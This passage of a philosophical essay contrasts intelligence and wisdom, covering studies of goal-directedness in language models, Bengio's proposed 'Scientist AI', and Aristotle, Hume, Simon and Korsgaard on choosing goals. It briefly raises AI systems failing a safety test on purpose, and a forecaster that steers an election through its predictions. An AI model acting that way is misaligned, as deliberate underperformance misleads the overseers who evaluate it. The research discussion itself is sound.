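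Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure inclination separately from ability. They asked how far a language model uses the abilities it has when someone gives it a goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices produce towers that average 15 centimeters, and the model measures blocks well enough to reach 17. If its towers average 16.5 centimeters, it scores 0.75. Another model measures so poorly that it could reach only 16 centimeters. If it does, it scores 1, even though its towers are shorter.

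Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs each for three, four and five blocks. The models worked in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 centimeters high. There were four tasks:

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the highest tower of two |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible |
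| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random errors and distractions |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights in advance |

Each measurement was off by about 10%, but the models could take unlimited measurements. To estimate a model's abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested it separately on the parts of each task, such as finding the height of a single block. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed every part as well as it had in these tests.

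Several models used their abilities fully when they only had to divide the blocks. In the two tasks that required measuring, all of them seemed to fall short, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close that the difference might be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again but did not, and built towers that were not the best possible.

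The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its information gathering, but it still did much worse than its abilities allowed. Everitt and colleagues also found that the Gemini models mostly did better when they went through the parts one by one in a single long conversation, so conversation length does not fully explain the shortfall.

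This may not be a lack of motivation. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, as Everitt and colleagues point out, so a model that stops measuring early may be doing what its training rewarded. Because the score covers only the goal in the instructions, a low score could mean that a model pursues no goal very hard, or that it also pursues a different one.

### Looking inside the model

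Researchers can also look for goals inside a system instead of inferring them from behavior. In an early, discouraging attempt, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to identify a network's task from its internal numbers. The program did no better than chance. Systems can evidently pursue the same goal in many ways, although results from such simple networks are weak evidence about large language models.

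Arghal, Chen and colleagues had more success in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) by examining a model's internal activity during a task. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to navigate text-based mazes. They then trained programs called probes to reconstruct the model's internal map of the maze from that activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the reconstructed map. Many apparent lapses may therefore come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a lack of effort.

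This changes how one should read Everitt and colleagues' results. A model that measures blocks well in a separate exercise may still misjudge its situation during a larger task, and then do its best given that misjudgment. But the 57.9% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The probes identified only about 70% of the squares correctly, and with only four possible directions, some wrong moves will look right on a faulty map by chance. Arghal and colleagues also have not shown that the map causes the moves.

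Arghal and colleagues' model sometimes pursued things it hadn't been asked to get. In mazes that contained a key but no door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

Neither study shows how goal-directed the leading models of late 2026 are. Everitt and colleagues had to leave out reasoning models because they kept making up the simulated world's responses, and Arghal and colleagues tested only one model. The scores are out of date, but the distinction between ability and inclination doesn't depend on them.

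### A bored child, a forecaster and an easy target

Suppose a gifted child finds a reasoning test boring and ticks boxes at random. If intelligence is the ability to find plans that achieve a given goal, she is still intelligent, because she would do well if she tried. The definition classifies her correctly, but many measures of intelligence do not. A test scored only on results ranks her with children who cannot solve the puzzles.

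If a student does badly on puzzles, Everitt and colleagues' formula can distinguish inability from lack of interest only if she tries at the exercises that measure her ability. If those bore her equally, her estimated ability falls along with her results, and she may even get a perfect score for goal-directedness. Kenton and colleagues' approach suggests a better experiment, changing what a good result leads to. If her marks jump when she hears that a high mark will let her go home early, her earlier marks reflected a lack of interest. If they don't, she may be unable to do the puzzles or may not want to go home. Arghal and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI systems, which might fail a safety test on purpose if failing served some other goal.

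A system that answers questions but pursues no goal raises the opposite problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building one. The paper argues that understanding the world is separate from acting on it to achieve goals, although people do both. Its "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses them to estimate how probable an answer is. A hospital manager could ask it how likely each of 10,000 plans is to shorten the waiting list, and choose the best. The system would have done most of the work of finding the plan without having the goal of shortening the list.

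Such a system can be highly intelligent under the definition, because the goal can come from the person who asks. Under other accounts, it would count as less intelligent. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads MIRI, describe intelligence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as predicting the world and steering it toward an outcome, but the forecaster only predicts. Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict combined with the ability to benefit from one's predictions, and it is unclear what could benefit a system that wants nothing.

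When there are few enough plans to check them all, it may not take much to turn prediction into steering. A short program could ask the forecaster about each of 10,000 plans and carry out the best one, and most of the skill would still be the forecaster's. But a program couldn't ask about all of 2.4 quintillion operating schedules, so steering would also require skill in choosing which ones to ask about.

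One might object that the forecaster does have the goal of answering correctly. Kenton and colleagues' test makes this objection more precise. The test is whether the forecaster would change its answers if they had different effects. Suppose its prediction about an election influences how people vote. If it chooses a prediction because publishing it will make it come true, it is steering the election. Bengio and colleagues would prevent this by asking the forecaster about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence. A forecaster that answers only that question gives the same answer regardless of the effects. However, their proposal is a research plan, and they take seriously the possibility that goal-seeking behavior could emerge in training anyway.

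An agent can also succeed more often by adopting an easier goal. Suppose the hospital manager abandons her target and accepts any plan that keeps the waiting list from growing. If half of the 10,000 plans do this, she can easily succeed. If intelligence meant how often an agent attains its own goals, she would count as more intelligent than a colleague who aims higher and sometimes fails, and the stone would count as more intelligent than either of them.

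Measures that account for difficulty remove most of this advantage. A target that half of the plans meet is worth only one bit of optimization power instead of 10, and search efficiency cannot exceed 0.3. MacDermott and colleagues' score also tends to fall as the goal gets easier. In one of their experiments, an agent crossed a small grid while wind sometimes blew it toward a cliff. As they enlarged the goal area, the agent's score for reaching it fell, even though the agent behaved optimally each time, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded.

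But the score stayed high when the researchers searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's behavior. The agent always headed for the nearest squares in the goal area, so it seemed to want only those squares. A tester who doesn't know the real goal may therefore think an agent has a more demanding goal than it does.

Judging the agent by a goal that someone else has fixed solves the problem more directly. A manager who lowers her target has then failed to reach the one she was given. But every change of goal now looks like a failure. She gets the same low score whether she drops the target because she is tired of it or because she has realized that the most urgent patients should come first.

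## Wisdom, cleverness and the choice of goals

If wisdom is the ability to choose goals well, a manager who drops her target for the sake of urgent patients may be wise, but one who drops it just because she is tired of it is not. Aristotle, who wrote the classic account of this kind of wisdom in the fourth century BC, held that a wise person has good goals, but he did not clearly say that the person chooses them through wisdom.

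### Cleverness, virtue and practical wisdom

Aristotle contrasts cleverness with practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. In the chapter where he draws the contrast, he asks why anyone needs practical wisdom. He considers the objection that good people already do good things, and that everyone else could take a wise person's advice, just as people who want to be healthy go to a doctor instead of studying medicine.

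Aristotle describes cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever goal we have set ourselves. It deserves praise if the goal is noble, and is mere ruthlessness if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but cleverness is not enough for it. Reasoning about what to do starts from a premise about what is best, and Aristotle thinks that only a good person sees the right premise, because vice makes people mistaken about it. He concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

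Aristotle also argues that nobody can be fully good without practical wisdom. People who are brave or generous by nature easily go astray without insight, as Saint-Andre (2024) explains in *Walking with Aristotle*. Aristotle compares them to a powerful body that moves without sight and falls all the harder.

So far, this fits the modern definitions fairly well, since cleverness is skill at attaining goals and the villain's problem is his goals. But Aristotle then writes that virtue of character, meaning settled dispositions such as courage and generosity, makes us aim at the right target, and practical wisdom makes us do what leads to it. Taken literally, this makes practical wisdom a kind of goal attainment that serves only good goals, and those goals come from character.

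In the hospital, the manager's character would make her care about patients, and with practical wisdom she would see that caring for them means treating urgent cases first. Finding free operating slots for those cases takes only cleverness, and a bad person could do it equally well.

### Who sets the goal?

Scholars disagree about how literally to take Aristotle's division of labor. Jessica Moss (2011), in *Virtue Makes the Goal Right*, revived the literal reading. On her interpretation, upbringing trains people to enjoy some activities and dislike others. The things they have enjoyed then appear good to them through *phantasia* (roughly, imagination) and become their goals. Reason can label such a goal as good and plan how to reach it, but doesn't supply it.

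Bermúdez, in *Can reason establish the goals of action?*, collects passages in which Aristotle says that we deliberate about what leads to our goals and never about the goals themselves. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. Aristotle also compares goals to the hypotheses from which a theoretical proof begins, and he thinks arguments have little effect on people with a bad upbringing. Bermúdez adds that Aristotle never describes a vicious person who reforms through philosophy.

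In *Aristotle on the Cognition of Value*, Hämäläinen defends the older and more popular view that reason has to discern which goals are good. Many pleasant things are bad for us, so we cannot tell from pleasure which ones to pursue, and Aristotle says that desire should obey reason. Someone with good habits might do the right thing because she enjoys it, but on Hämäläinen's reading, full virtue requires her to do it because it is part of living well.

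One sentence in Book VI bears directly on the matter, but the Greek is ambiguous. Aristotle writes that good deliberation is correctness about what is useful toward the end, "of which" practical wisdom is the true conception. "Of which" could refer either to the end or to what is useful toward it. Hämäläinen prefers the second reading, though he thinks that a wise person still needs a correct conception of the end to deliberate well.

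Much also depends on how we read the phrase for what practical wisdom gets right, literally "the things toward" the target. The translation headed *Of the uses of wisdom and prudence* has "the rightness of the means", which suggests choosing a method, as a doctor chooses a drug. But the things toward a goal may include what counts as reaching it. Suppose someone wants to be a good friend, and a friend with a gambling habit asks her for a loan. If she should refuse, it is because refusing is what being a good friend amounts to in this situation, not because it will produce friendship later.

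David Wiggins, Terence Irwin and John McDowell interpret Aristotle as holding that character supplies a vague goal, such as living well, and reason works out what it consists of. Irwin calls Aristotle's statements that reason does not deal with ends "at least misleading". Bermúdez objects that some of Aristotle's own examples of goals, such as health and wealth, are already quite definite. He is right about the examples, but even a definite goal can leave a lot open. Someone who wants to be healthy may still have to decide whether a longer life is worth more pain.

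*Reason in Action in Aristotle* argues that practical wisdom can have a part in making the target right even if virtue does so. A few lines later, Aristotle says that virtue makes our decisions right, yet decisions also need practical wisdom because they result from deliberation. The paper also argues that the literal reading, on which practical wisdom only finds the means, doesn't solve Aristotle's puzzle about why a good person needs it, since a good person could ask someone else for the means. On the paper's own reading, practical wisdom includes acting with an understanding of why the action is a fine one, which no adviser can do for another person.

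This makes better sense of the chapter but does not show where the right goal comes from. There may be no single answer. *Commentary on Pearson* supports a "Combo" reading, in which some goals come from reason, some from desire and some from both.

On all of these readings, a practically wise person has good goals, but good goals alone do not make anyone wise. If Moss is right, the modern definition assigns the selection of goals to wisdom, whereas Aristotle assigned it to upbringing. If Wiggins, Irwin and McDowell are right, wisdom does select goals, but mainly by working out what a more general goal requires. The manager did this when she held a larger goal fixed and asked whether a shorter list served it. Whether reasoning can also justify the most general goals is a separate question.

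### Knowing how to live

Most philosophers who write about wisdom today connect it with knowing how to live well, but they disagree about what a wise person has to know and whether they also have to act on it. The broadest account is Robert Nozick's from 1989, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) quotes at length. He defined wisdom as what people need to understand to live well, cope with life's central problems and avoid its dangers.

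Nozick listed some fifteen things that a wise person understands. Only a few concern the choice of goals, such as which goals and values are most important, what things are truly worth, and when one has achieved enough of a goal. Others concern dangers, human motives, unavoidable limits and how to deal with tragedy. The list also includes the means that will reach one's goals "without too great a cost", so for him wisdom can include finding an efficient plan, which is almost exactly how AI theorists define intelligence.

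Stephen Grimm (2015) gives a more compact account, with three necessary conditions for wisdom. A wise person must know what is good or important for well-being, where she stands in relation to it, and a strategy for obtaining it. For example, someone who knows that friendship matters but hasn't noticed that she has neglected her friends for years would meet the first condition but not the second.

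The condition about strategy may count too much knowledge as wisdom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who differ only in that one knows how to open a blocked airway by puncturing the neck. That knowledge could matter enormously to someone's well-being, but it would be odd to call that person wiser for having it. One could limit the condition to general knowledge about living well, but then a wise person might have little to say to someone with a particular problem.

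Both accounts focus on knowledge, and people can know how to live well without wanting to. Dennis Whitcomb imagines a deeply depressed man who knows a great deal about life but has no ambition except to stay in his room. Whitcomb says he would take the man's advice to heart and consider him wise. Whitcomb also thinks a deeply evil person could be wise.

If wisdom is an ability, Whitcomb seems to be right that the depressed man is wise, since he could choose good goals if he cared to, just as a gifted child who ticks boxes at random could solve the puzzles. Aristotle thought that practical wisdom differs from a skill in how deliberate errors count. A musician who plays a wrong note on purpose is better than one who cannot help it, but someone who knowingly does the wrong thing is less wise than someone who does it by mistake. People use "wise" both for giving good advice and for living well,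 and Whitcomb's example is more persuasive for the first use, because the man gives good advice.

Sharon Ryan's theory requires a commitment as well as beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom*, an earlier entry that sets out her "Deep Rationality Theory", a person is wise if and only if she

- has a wide variety of justified beliefs on a wide variety of valuable academic subjects,
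- has a wide variety of justified beliefs on how to live rationally, which includes moral and practical rationality as well as rationality in what one believes,
- is committed to living rationally, and
- has very few unjustified beliefs and is sensitive to her limitations.

Ryan requires justified beliefs instead of knowledge because knowledge has to be true. Much of what people believed in antiquity was false, so a theory that required extensive knowledge might imply that neither Socrates nor Confucius was wise. Likewise, a person with good reasons for her goals can be wise in Ryan's sense even if the goals turn out to be mistaken.

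If living rationally meant only taking suitable means to one's ends, an efficient villain might qualify as wise. Sharon Ryan rules this out by requiring moral rationality too, although the philosophers Fileva and Tresan note that she doesn't say whether her list of kinds of rationality is complete. Her condition about academic subjects is also controversial. Shane Ryan, another philosopher, argues that people could be wise while knowing hardly any physics or chemistry, both in the distant past and today.

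Jason Swartwood models wisdom on expert skill, such as that of experienced firefighters. This helps explain why wise people often see what to do without working it out. But firefighters do not have to decide whether putting out fires is worthwhile, and Cheng-hung Tsai, who also defends a skill model, concedes that skilled people need not deliberate about the goal of their skill. Matt Stichter discusses another difficulty. People develop skills through feedback, such as seeing that a fire is out, but it is hard to find out whether one has got things morally right. Someone who gave up a career for her family, for example, may never learn whether that was the better choice.

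The essayist Paul Graham (2007), in *Is It Worth Being Wise?*, distinguishes wise people from smart people without mentioning goals. He suggests that a wise person does well on average across all situations, while a smart person does spectacularly well in a few. For example, someone who scores 10 out of 10 in two situations and 3 in eight others has higher peaks than someone who scores 7 in all ten, but a lower average (4.4). Wisdom in this sense is close to what Legg and Hutter call intelligence, which is success across many environments. Graham's comparison also needs a scale for outcomes, and setting that scale requires deciding what is worth achieving.

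### What psychologists include

The psychologist Robert Sternberg's balance theory defines wisdom as using one's abilities, guided by values, to achieve a common good. A wise person balances her own interests, other people's and those of larger groups such as her community, over both the short and the long term. She also decides whether to adapt to her surroundings, change them or move to different ones. This definition fixes the common good as the final goal. A wise person works out what the common good requires, but someone who chose a different final goal would not count as wise, however carefully she had thought about it.

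Paul Baltes and his colleagues in Berlin treated wisdom as expertise about the conduct and meaning of life. They had people think aloud about problems such as what to consider when a fifteen-year-old girl wants to get married right away. Raters then scored the answers on five criteria: factual knowledge about life, knowledge of how to handle its problems, awareness of people's circumstances and stages of life, tolerance of different values, and recognition of uncertainty. Baltes and Ursula Staudinger described wisdom as bringing mind and virtue together, so their concept includes good aims. But the raters scored what people said about someone else's problem, so someone with bad aims who knew enough about life could presumably score well.

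The 2020 "common wisdom model" by Igor Grossmann and colleagues combines features that many wisdom researchers accept. One part is metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), which here includes recognizing the limits of one's knowledge and considering other points of view. The other part is moral aspirations, such as balancing one's own interests with other people's. Grossmann's encyclopedia entry *Wisdom* (2024) similarly describes wisdom as involving sound judgment in complex situations, intellectual humility and self-reflection.

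These theories include judgments about how people ought to live, which experiments cannot confirm. Swartwood argues for this reason that research on how people think cannot by itself tell us what wisdom is, and that psychologists may be measuring something else. The accounts compare as follows:

| Account | Does a wise person need good goals? | What else does she need? |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | Yes | Cleverness, and judgment about what a good goal requires |
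| Nozick | Yes, and she understands which goals matter most | An understanding of means, dangers, people and limits |
| Grimm | She has to know what is good and, on the encyclopedia's reading, live well | Knowledge of where she stands and of a strategy |
| Whitcomb | No, she only has to know how to live well | Knowledge of academic subjects |
| Ryan | She needs justified beliefs about how to live, which could be mistaken | Justified beliefs on many subjects, and sensitivity to her limitations |
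| Sternberg | Yes, the common good | Skill at balancing interests |
| Berlin model | Yes in the theory, no in the test | Knowledge of life, tolerance and recognition of uncertainty |
| Common wisdom model | Yes, in the form of moral aspirations | Humility and attention to other points of view |

None of them treats good goals as enough. Three cases show what is missing.

### Good goals by luck

Suppose a woman grew up in a family that nursed its sick neighbors, and she now wants most of all for people to get care when they need it. If the family next door had raised her, she would want most of all to be rich. She has never thought about why care matters more than money.

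The modern definition is better than one that requires only good goals, which would count her as wise. It requires an ability to choose, revise and drop goals, which she has not shown. Like last year's plan in the hospital manager's drawer, her goals work until the situation changes. When a dying patient refuses further treatment, she may keep pressing him to accept it because she does not know what the care was for.

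According to the Aristotelian theory that the Jubilee Centre for Character and Virtues (2023) draws on in its report on practical wisdom, young people can acquire good traits through habit and role models, but without practical wisdom their moral life will be "fragmented, uncritical and lacking in intrinsic value". Similarly, someone who has only memorized the right answers about how to live well cannot explain them or adapt them for a friend whose life is different.

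However, her luck cannot be the reason she isn't wise. If Moss is right about Aristotle, everyone's basic goals come from upbringing, including a wise person's. Even if Moss is wrong, nobody chooses goals without already having some. A wise person may have got her goals from the same kind of childhood, but she can see what they require in a new situation, notice when two of them conflict and give one up for a good reason.

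### Somebody else's goal

A counselor helps people pursue goals that are not hers to choose. Suppose a man tells her he wants to make peace with his sister after years of silence. She does not ask whether he should want this. She notices that he gets angry whenever he mentions their mother's will, and suggests that he leave the will out of his first letter. They also talk about what he will do if his sister doesn't answer.

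The counselor seems wise, but under the modern definitions she is only intelligent, because her client has set the goal and she helps him attain it. This fits badly with how people think about wisdom. In many cultures, the wise person is the one others go to for advice. *Wisdom and the Folk Theory*, a 2022 presentation, likewise includes helping to guide other people's choices in its account of wisdom.

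Some counseling does use the ability to select goals, only on someone else's behalf. If the man did not know whether he wanted to make peace or just to be proved right, she could help him work that out. But in this example he knows what he wants, and she still seems wise.

Unlike a clever adviser, the counselor keeps the man's other concerns in view. A clever adviser might tell him to pretend to be seriously ill, since his sister would probably come at once. That plan attains the stated goal quickly and with little effort. The counselor rejects it because he also wants his sister to trust him, although he never said so. Her advice could be called efficient planning if trust were added to the goal, but someone would first have to notice that the stated goal was incomplete. Noticing this takes some understanding of what matters to people, which Nozick and Grimm both count as part of wisdom.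 The definition of wisdom as goal selection covers it only if completing someone's goal counts as selecting one.

### Good intentions and bad judgment

Suppose a man wants above all to be kind and honest, but misjudges every situation. He tells jokes to a widow who wants to be left in peace, lends money to a friend with a gambling habit, and frankly criticizes a nervous colleague when she is about to resign.

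By the modern definitions, he has chosen his goals wisely but pursues them unintelligently. But in ordinary usage, people would call him well-meaning and hardly wise. He may also be an excellent engineer who plans complicated projects easily. He lacks something closer to the perceptiveness that the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse includes in practical wisdom, such as the ability to see that someone who is smiling is hurt.

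If only the choice of final goals counts, the definition makes the man wise. A defender of the definition might reply that he did choose a bad goal, because he should not have chosen to cheer up the widow. But that goal was instrumental, and almost every plan consists of instrumental goals. If choosing them well is wisdom, then most planning is wisdom and intelligence covers little.

It might help to count deciding what a final goal amounts to in a particular situation as part of goal selection. Kindness that afternoon means leaving the widow in peace, just as friendship means refusing the loan. The man would then be bad at selecting goals after all. This revision brings the definition much closer to Aristotle, but it no longer separates wisdom cleanly from intelligence, because deciding what kindness requires and planning how to achieve a goal both depend on reading the situation correctly.

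Suppose next that the man realizes how often he misjudges people and starts asking his sister before he acts. His goals are the same and his own judgment is no better, but he is much wiser because he now knows his limits. Ryan, the Berlin group and Grossmann all include this knowledge in wisdom, but the definition of wisdom as goal selection doesn't cover it.

He has also found a partial answer to Aristotle's puzzle about why people can't simply take a wise person's advice. To benefit from his sister's judgment, he needs enough judgment of his own to notice when a situation calls for it and to know that she is a better person to ask than the friend who gambles. Humility is not enough to make him wise either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people who believe they are not wise are correct.

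The modern definition of wisdom therefore covers what the clever villain lacks, and also the ability to revise goals, which the woman with the lucky upbringing lacks. It leaves out judgment of particular situations and knowledge of one's own limits. A theorist defining a technical term can assign both to intelligence. But the man who jokes with widows would then count as wise, even though he misjudges how to behave at a funeral.

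## Whether reason can choose final goals

The hospital manager doubts her target because a short waiting list may not get people treated, so she is still serving a goal she already had. If all reasoning about goals works this way, choosing goals well is just a form of goal attainment, and "wisdom" does not name a separate ability. If some reasoning about goals does not serve a goal the person already has, there must be a way to reason well or badly about a final goal, which by definition serves no further goal.

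### The collapse argument

A teacher who is about to retire could live by the sea or near her grandchildren. She decides to live near her grandchildren because she expects to be happier there. She seems to have chosen a goal, but happiness was her goal all along, and she only worked out how to get more of it. One can argue that this always happens:

1. Choosing a goal well means choosing it by a standard.
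2. A standard is itself a further goal.
3. Choosing what best serves a further goal is goal attainment.

It follows that choosing goals well means attaining higher-level goals. This argument is a reconstruction of a common line of thought, not a quotation from any one philosopher. Elijah Millgram's 1991 dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, describes and attacks something close to it. People wonder what could support a practical conclusion other than that it serves a goal or desire they already have. If nothing else could, we can reason about how to get what we want, but not about what to want in the first place.

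If the argument is sound, the teacher has at least one goal that she did not choose well. She can justify living near her grandchildren because it makes her happy, and perhaps justify her happiness by something larger, but eventually she reaches a goal that she has no standard for judging. Wisdom would then consist of applying intelligence to large goals and being lucky enough to have started with decent ones.

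### Hume and Simon

David Hume reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He thought that reasoning deals either with relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or with causes and effects, and that neither kind moves anyone to act by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to settle a debt, and people don't care what causes what if they are indifferent to both the cause and the effect. Hume inferred that reason cannot oppose a desire either, because only a contrary impulse could do that. Reason, he wrote, "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", and his "passions" include desires as well as emotions.

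Hume also argued that desires cannot be true or false because, unlike beliefs, they do not represent the world. In this respect, he thought, having a desire is like being thirsty or over five feet tall. A desire therefore cannot contradict anything we discover by reason. We call a desire unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when the person chooses means that won't work. For example, someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious stops longing for it once he learns that it isn't. Even in these cases, Hume says, the judgment is unreasonable, not the desire. He concludes that if neither mistake is present, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger.

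Hume thought we often seem to reason our way to our goals because some desires, such as kindness to children and the love of life, are so calm that we mistake them for reason. He took strength of mind to be the prevalence of calm desires over violent ones. The teacher would show it if she resisted an extravagant cruise and saved the money for her grandchildren. That could be a kind of wisdom, but it would be a trait of character rather than skill at reasoning about goals.

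Herbert Simon, who with Allen Newell had described problem solving as search, took a similar view of decisions. He called behavior "substantively rational" when it is appropriate for achieving given goals under given conditions. One of his examples is finding the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional requirements. Once the goal is set, the right answer depends only on the circumstances, such as what each food costs and contains. In *Reason in Human Affairs*, in a passage that Boris Smus quotes in his notes on the book, Simon called reason "wholly instrumental". He wrote that it cannot tell us where to go and can at best tell us how to get there.

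Hume and Simon can therefore accept the collapse argument for every goal except the final ones, which they consider beyond reasoning. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, objects that Hume took reasoning to concern only beliefs, when there are also reasons for acting. Parfit agrees that no desire is false, but argues that a desire can be irrational because it gives its owner no reason to act. He adds that our reason for doing something is usually not that we want to do it. When we read a book because it is witty, its wit is our reason both for reading it and for wanting to read it. In Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), he said that anyone who finds such reasons too strange to exist should also reject reasons for belief, and might then as well give up philosophy and science.

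This shows that reasons in general are not suspect, but a Humean can still distinguish believing from wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* illustrates the difference with a shopping trip. If I believe I have been shopping and discover that I haven't, I should drop the belief. If I intend to go shopping on Wednesday, discovering that I haven't gone yet gives me no reason to drop the intention, because an intention is more like an architect's blueprint than a sketch of a finished building. A Humean can say that we must revise our beliefs to fit the evidence because beliefs are supposed to match the world, and that nothing similarly requires us to revise our final desires.

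### Choosing without a standard

People can adopt goals without applying any standard. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser discussed a shopper who faces identical cans of soup and picks one. The teacher could likewise toss a coin to decide between learning the cello and learning Greek. If the cello wins, she has a new goal, though none of her other goals gave her a reason to prefer it to Greek.

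But the premise is about choosing *well*, and a coin toss is neither wise nor foolish. Her decision to toss a coin may be wise, for instance because more thought would waste time, but then she has used a standard. Picking therefore explains how we can get goals without reasoning, which Hume would have accepted, but it does not support the view that we can reason about them.

David Schmidtz's *Choosing Ends* (1994) describes goals that a person can achieve only by acquiring other goals. If the teacher fears an empty retirement and wants something to live for, she needs to start caring about something. She takes up the cello for that reason and comes to love it. Playing is now a final goal for her, even though she adopted it as a means. Humeans can agree that reasoning about means sometimes creates final goals in this way. The collapse argument still holds, because she chose the cello to serve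 her existing goal of a full life.

### Making a vague goal specific

The second premise, that a standard is a further goal, is easiest to believe when that goal is definite enough to settle the choice. David Wiggins pointed out in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975) that our goals are often too vague for that. For example, someone may want a satisfying profession or an interesting holiday and find it harder to work out what would count as one than how to get one.

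Suppose the teacher wants a good retirement but has no clear idea what that would be. She imagines a year of cruises, because her colleagues look forward to them. The thought of the fourth month bores her, and she realizes that she liked being needed as a teacher. A good retirement would therefore have to include being useful to somebody. Full-time charity work would achieve that but would also bring back the timetable she is glad to escape. She settles on tutoring two mornings a week and living near her daughter's family.

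She can only now look for means, such as an apartment. If everything near her daughter is too expensive, she has to ask whether a retirement in which she sees the family once a month would still be good, or just cheaper. Wiggins thought deliberation often goes back and forth like this, because practical difficulties make us look for a better description of what we want.

Tutoring is now part of what a good retirement is for her. Henry Richardson defined this relation between a specific goal and a vague one more exactly in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). Roughly, one goal specifies another if everything that satisfies the specific goal also satisfies the vague one, and the specific goal adds relevant details, such as where, when and with whom. He judged a specification by how well it fits the person's other goals and convictions, any of which she may also revise. The teacher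 therefore doesn't need one master goal to rank all her options.

A defender of the collapse argument could reply that the woman planning her retirement had a standard all along but couldn't put it into words. In Newell and Simon's terms, she generated candidates and checked them against a test, and her boredom at the thought of the cruise was the test's result. This is plausible for the cruise. But if she might have settled on a different retirement, without making any mistake, had she imagined the options in a different order, then no hidden test had fixed the answer in advance, and her reasoning partly determined her standard.

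Candace Vogler's account of practical reasons suggests another reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes her view that we nearly always have a "calculative" reason for what we do, meaning that the action is a step toward finishing something or a part of a larger whole. Someone who keeps chopping nuts after the salad is finished has no such reason. If tutoring is part of a good retirement as chopping is part of making a salad, one could call both goal attainment. The term would then also cover deciding what a good life consists of, which would still be a different ability from finding a cheap apartment. Optimization power and search efficiency don't measure the ability to decide this, because both require a test of success to be specified first.

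The defender could also say that fitting one's goals together is itself a goal. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) suggests why not every standard can be a goal. The tortoise accepts an argument's premises but insists that Achilles add the rule leading to the conclusion as another premise. It then demands a rule for using that premise, and so on, so they never reach the conclusion. Some rules have to guide reasoning without being premises. Similarly, if the teacher had to turn every standard into a goal before using it, she would need another standard for applying that goal, and would never choose anything.

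The second premise is therefore false as a general claim. Humeans should admit this, because they rely on an exception themselves. A person can take suitable means to her ends without having "taking suitable means" as one of those ends. Humeans can still doubt that any such standard applies to final goals.

Specification also has a limit, because someone may become very clear about what he wants without ever finding a reason to want something better. For example, someone whose aim in life is to be feared can reason carefully about what being feared consists of and fit it in with his other ambitions.

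Aurel Kolnai went further in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962). According to Kurt Sylvan's *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Kolnai and later Bernard Williams held that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. On this view, working out which apartment the teacher can afford is reasoning about facts, and a real estate agent who doesn't care about her retirement could do it equally well. Goal attainment then reduces to ordinary factual inquiry. But people sometimes know the best means to an end and fail to take it, and this doesn't look like a mistake about the facts.

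### Howard and the injections

Most philosophers agree that reason requires us to take the means to our ends. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008, first published in 1997), Christine Korsgaard asks where this requirement comes from. One of her examples is Howard, who will die young unless he has a course of injections. He knows this but refuses them because he is terrified of needles.

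Howard seems irrational, but it is hard to say why if a person's ends are whatever he wants most. He evidently wants to avoid needles more than he wants a long life, so refusing them is exactly the right means to his strongest end. By the same reasoning, nobody ever fails to take the means to his ends, because whatever people do shows what they wanted most. The requirement to take the means to one's ends then cannot guide anyone, because nobody can break it.

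Korsgaard concludes that having an end requires more than wanting something; it requires a commitment that can hold even against a stronger desire. As Wallace (2001) summarizes her view, choosing to do something means accepting a principle about which features of one's situation are reasons for action. Korsgaard argues that we can be required to take the means to our ends only if some ends are themselves required. She bases both requirements on autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself by one's own principles.

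If she is right, the third premise gets the order wrong. Serving a further goal is rational only if one has reason to pursue that goal, so goal attainment depends on a judgment about goals and cannot replace it.

The doubtful step is from people being committed to ends to reason requiring certain ends. Suppose Howard decided last week to have the injections and made an appointment, then ran out of the clinic. He has failed to carry out his own plan, whether or not reason requires anyone to want to live. A burglar who leaves his crowbar at home has also failed by his own standards, though nobody is required to burgle houses. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* likewise argues that people can be required to take the means to their ends even if there are no moral requirements.

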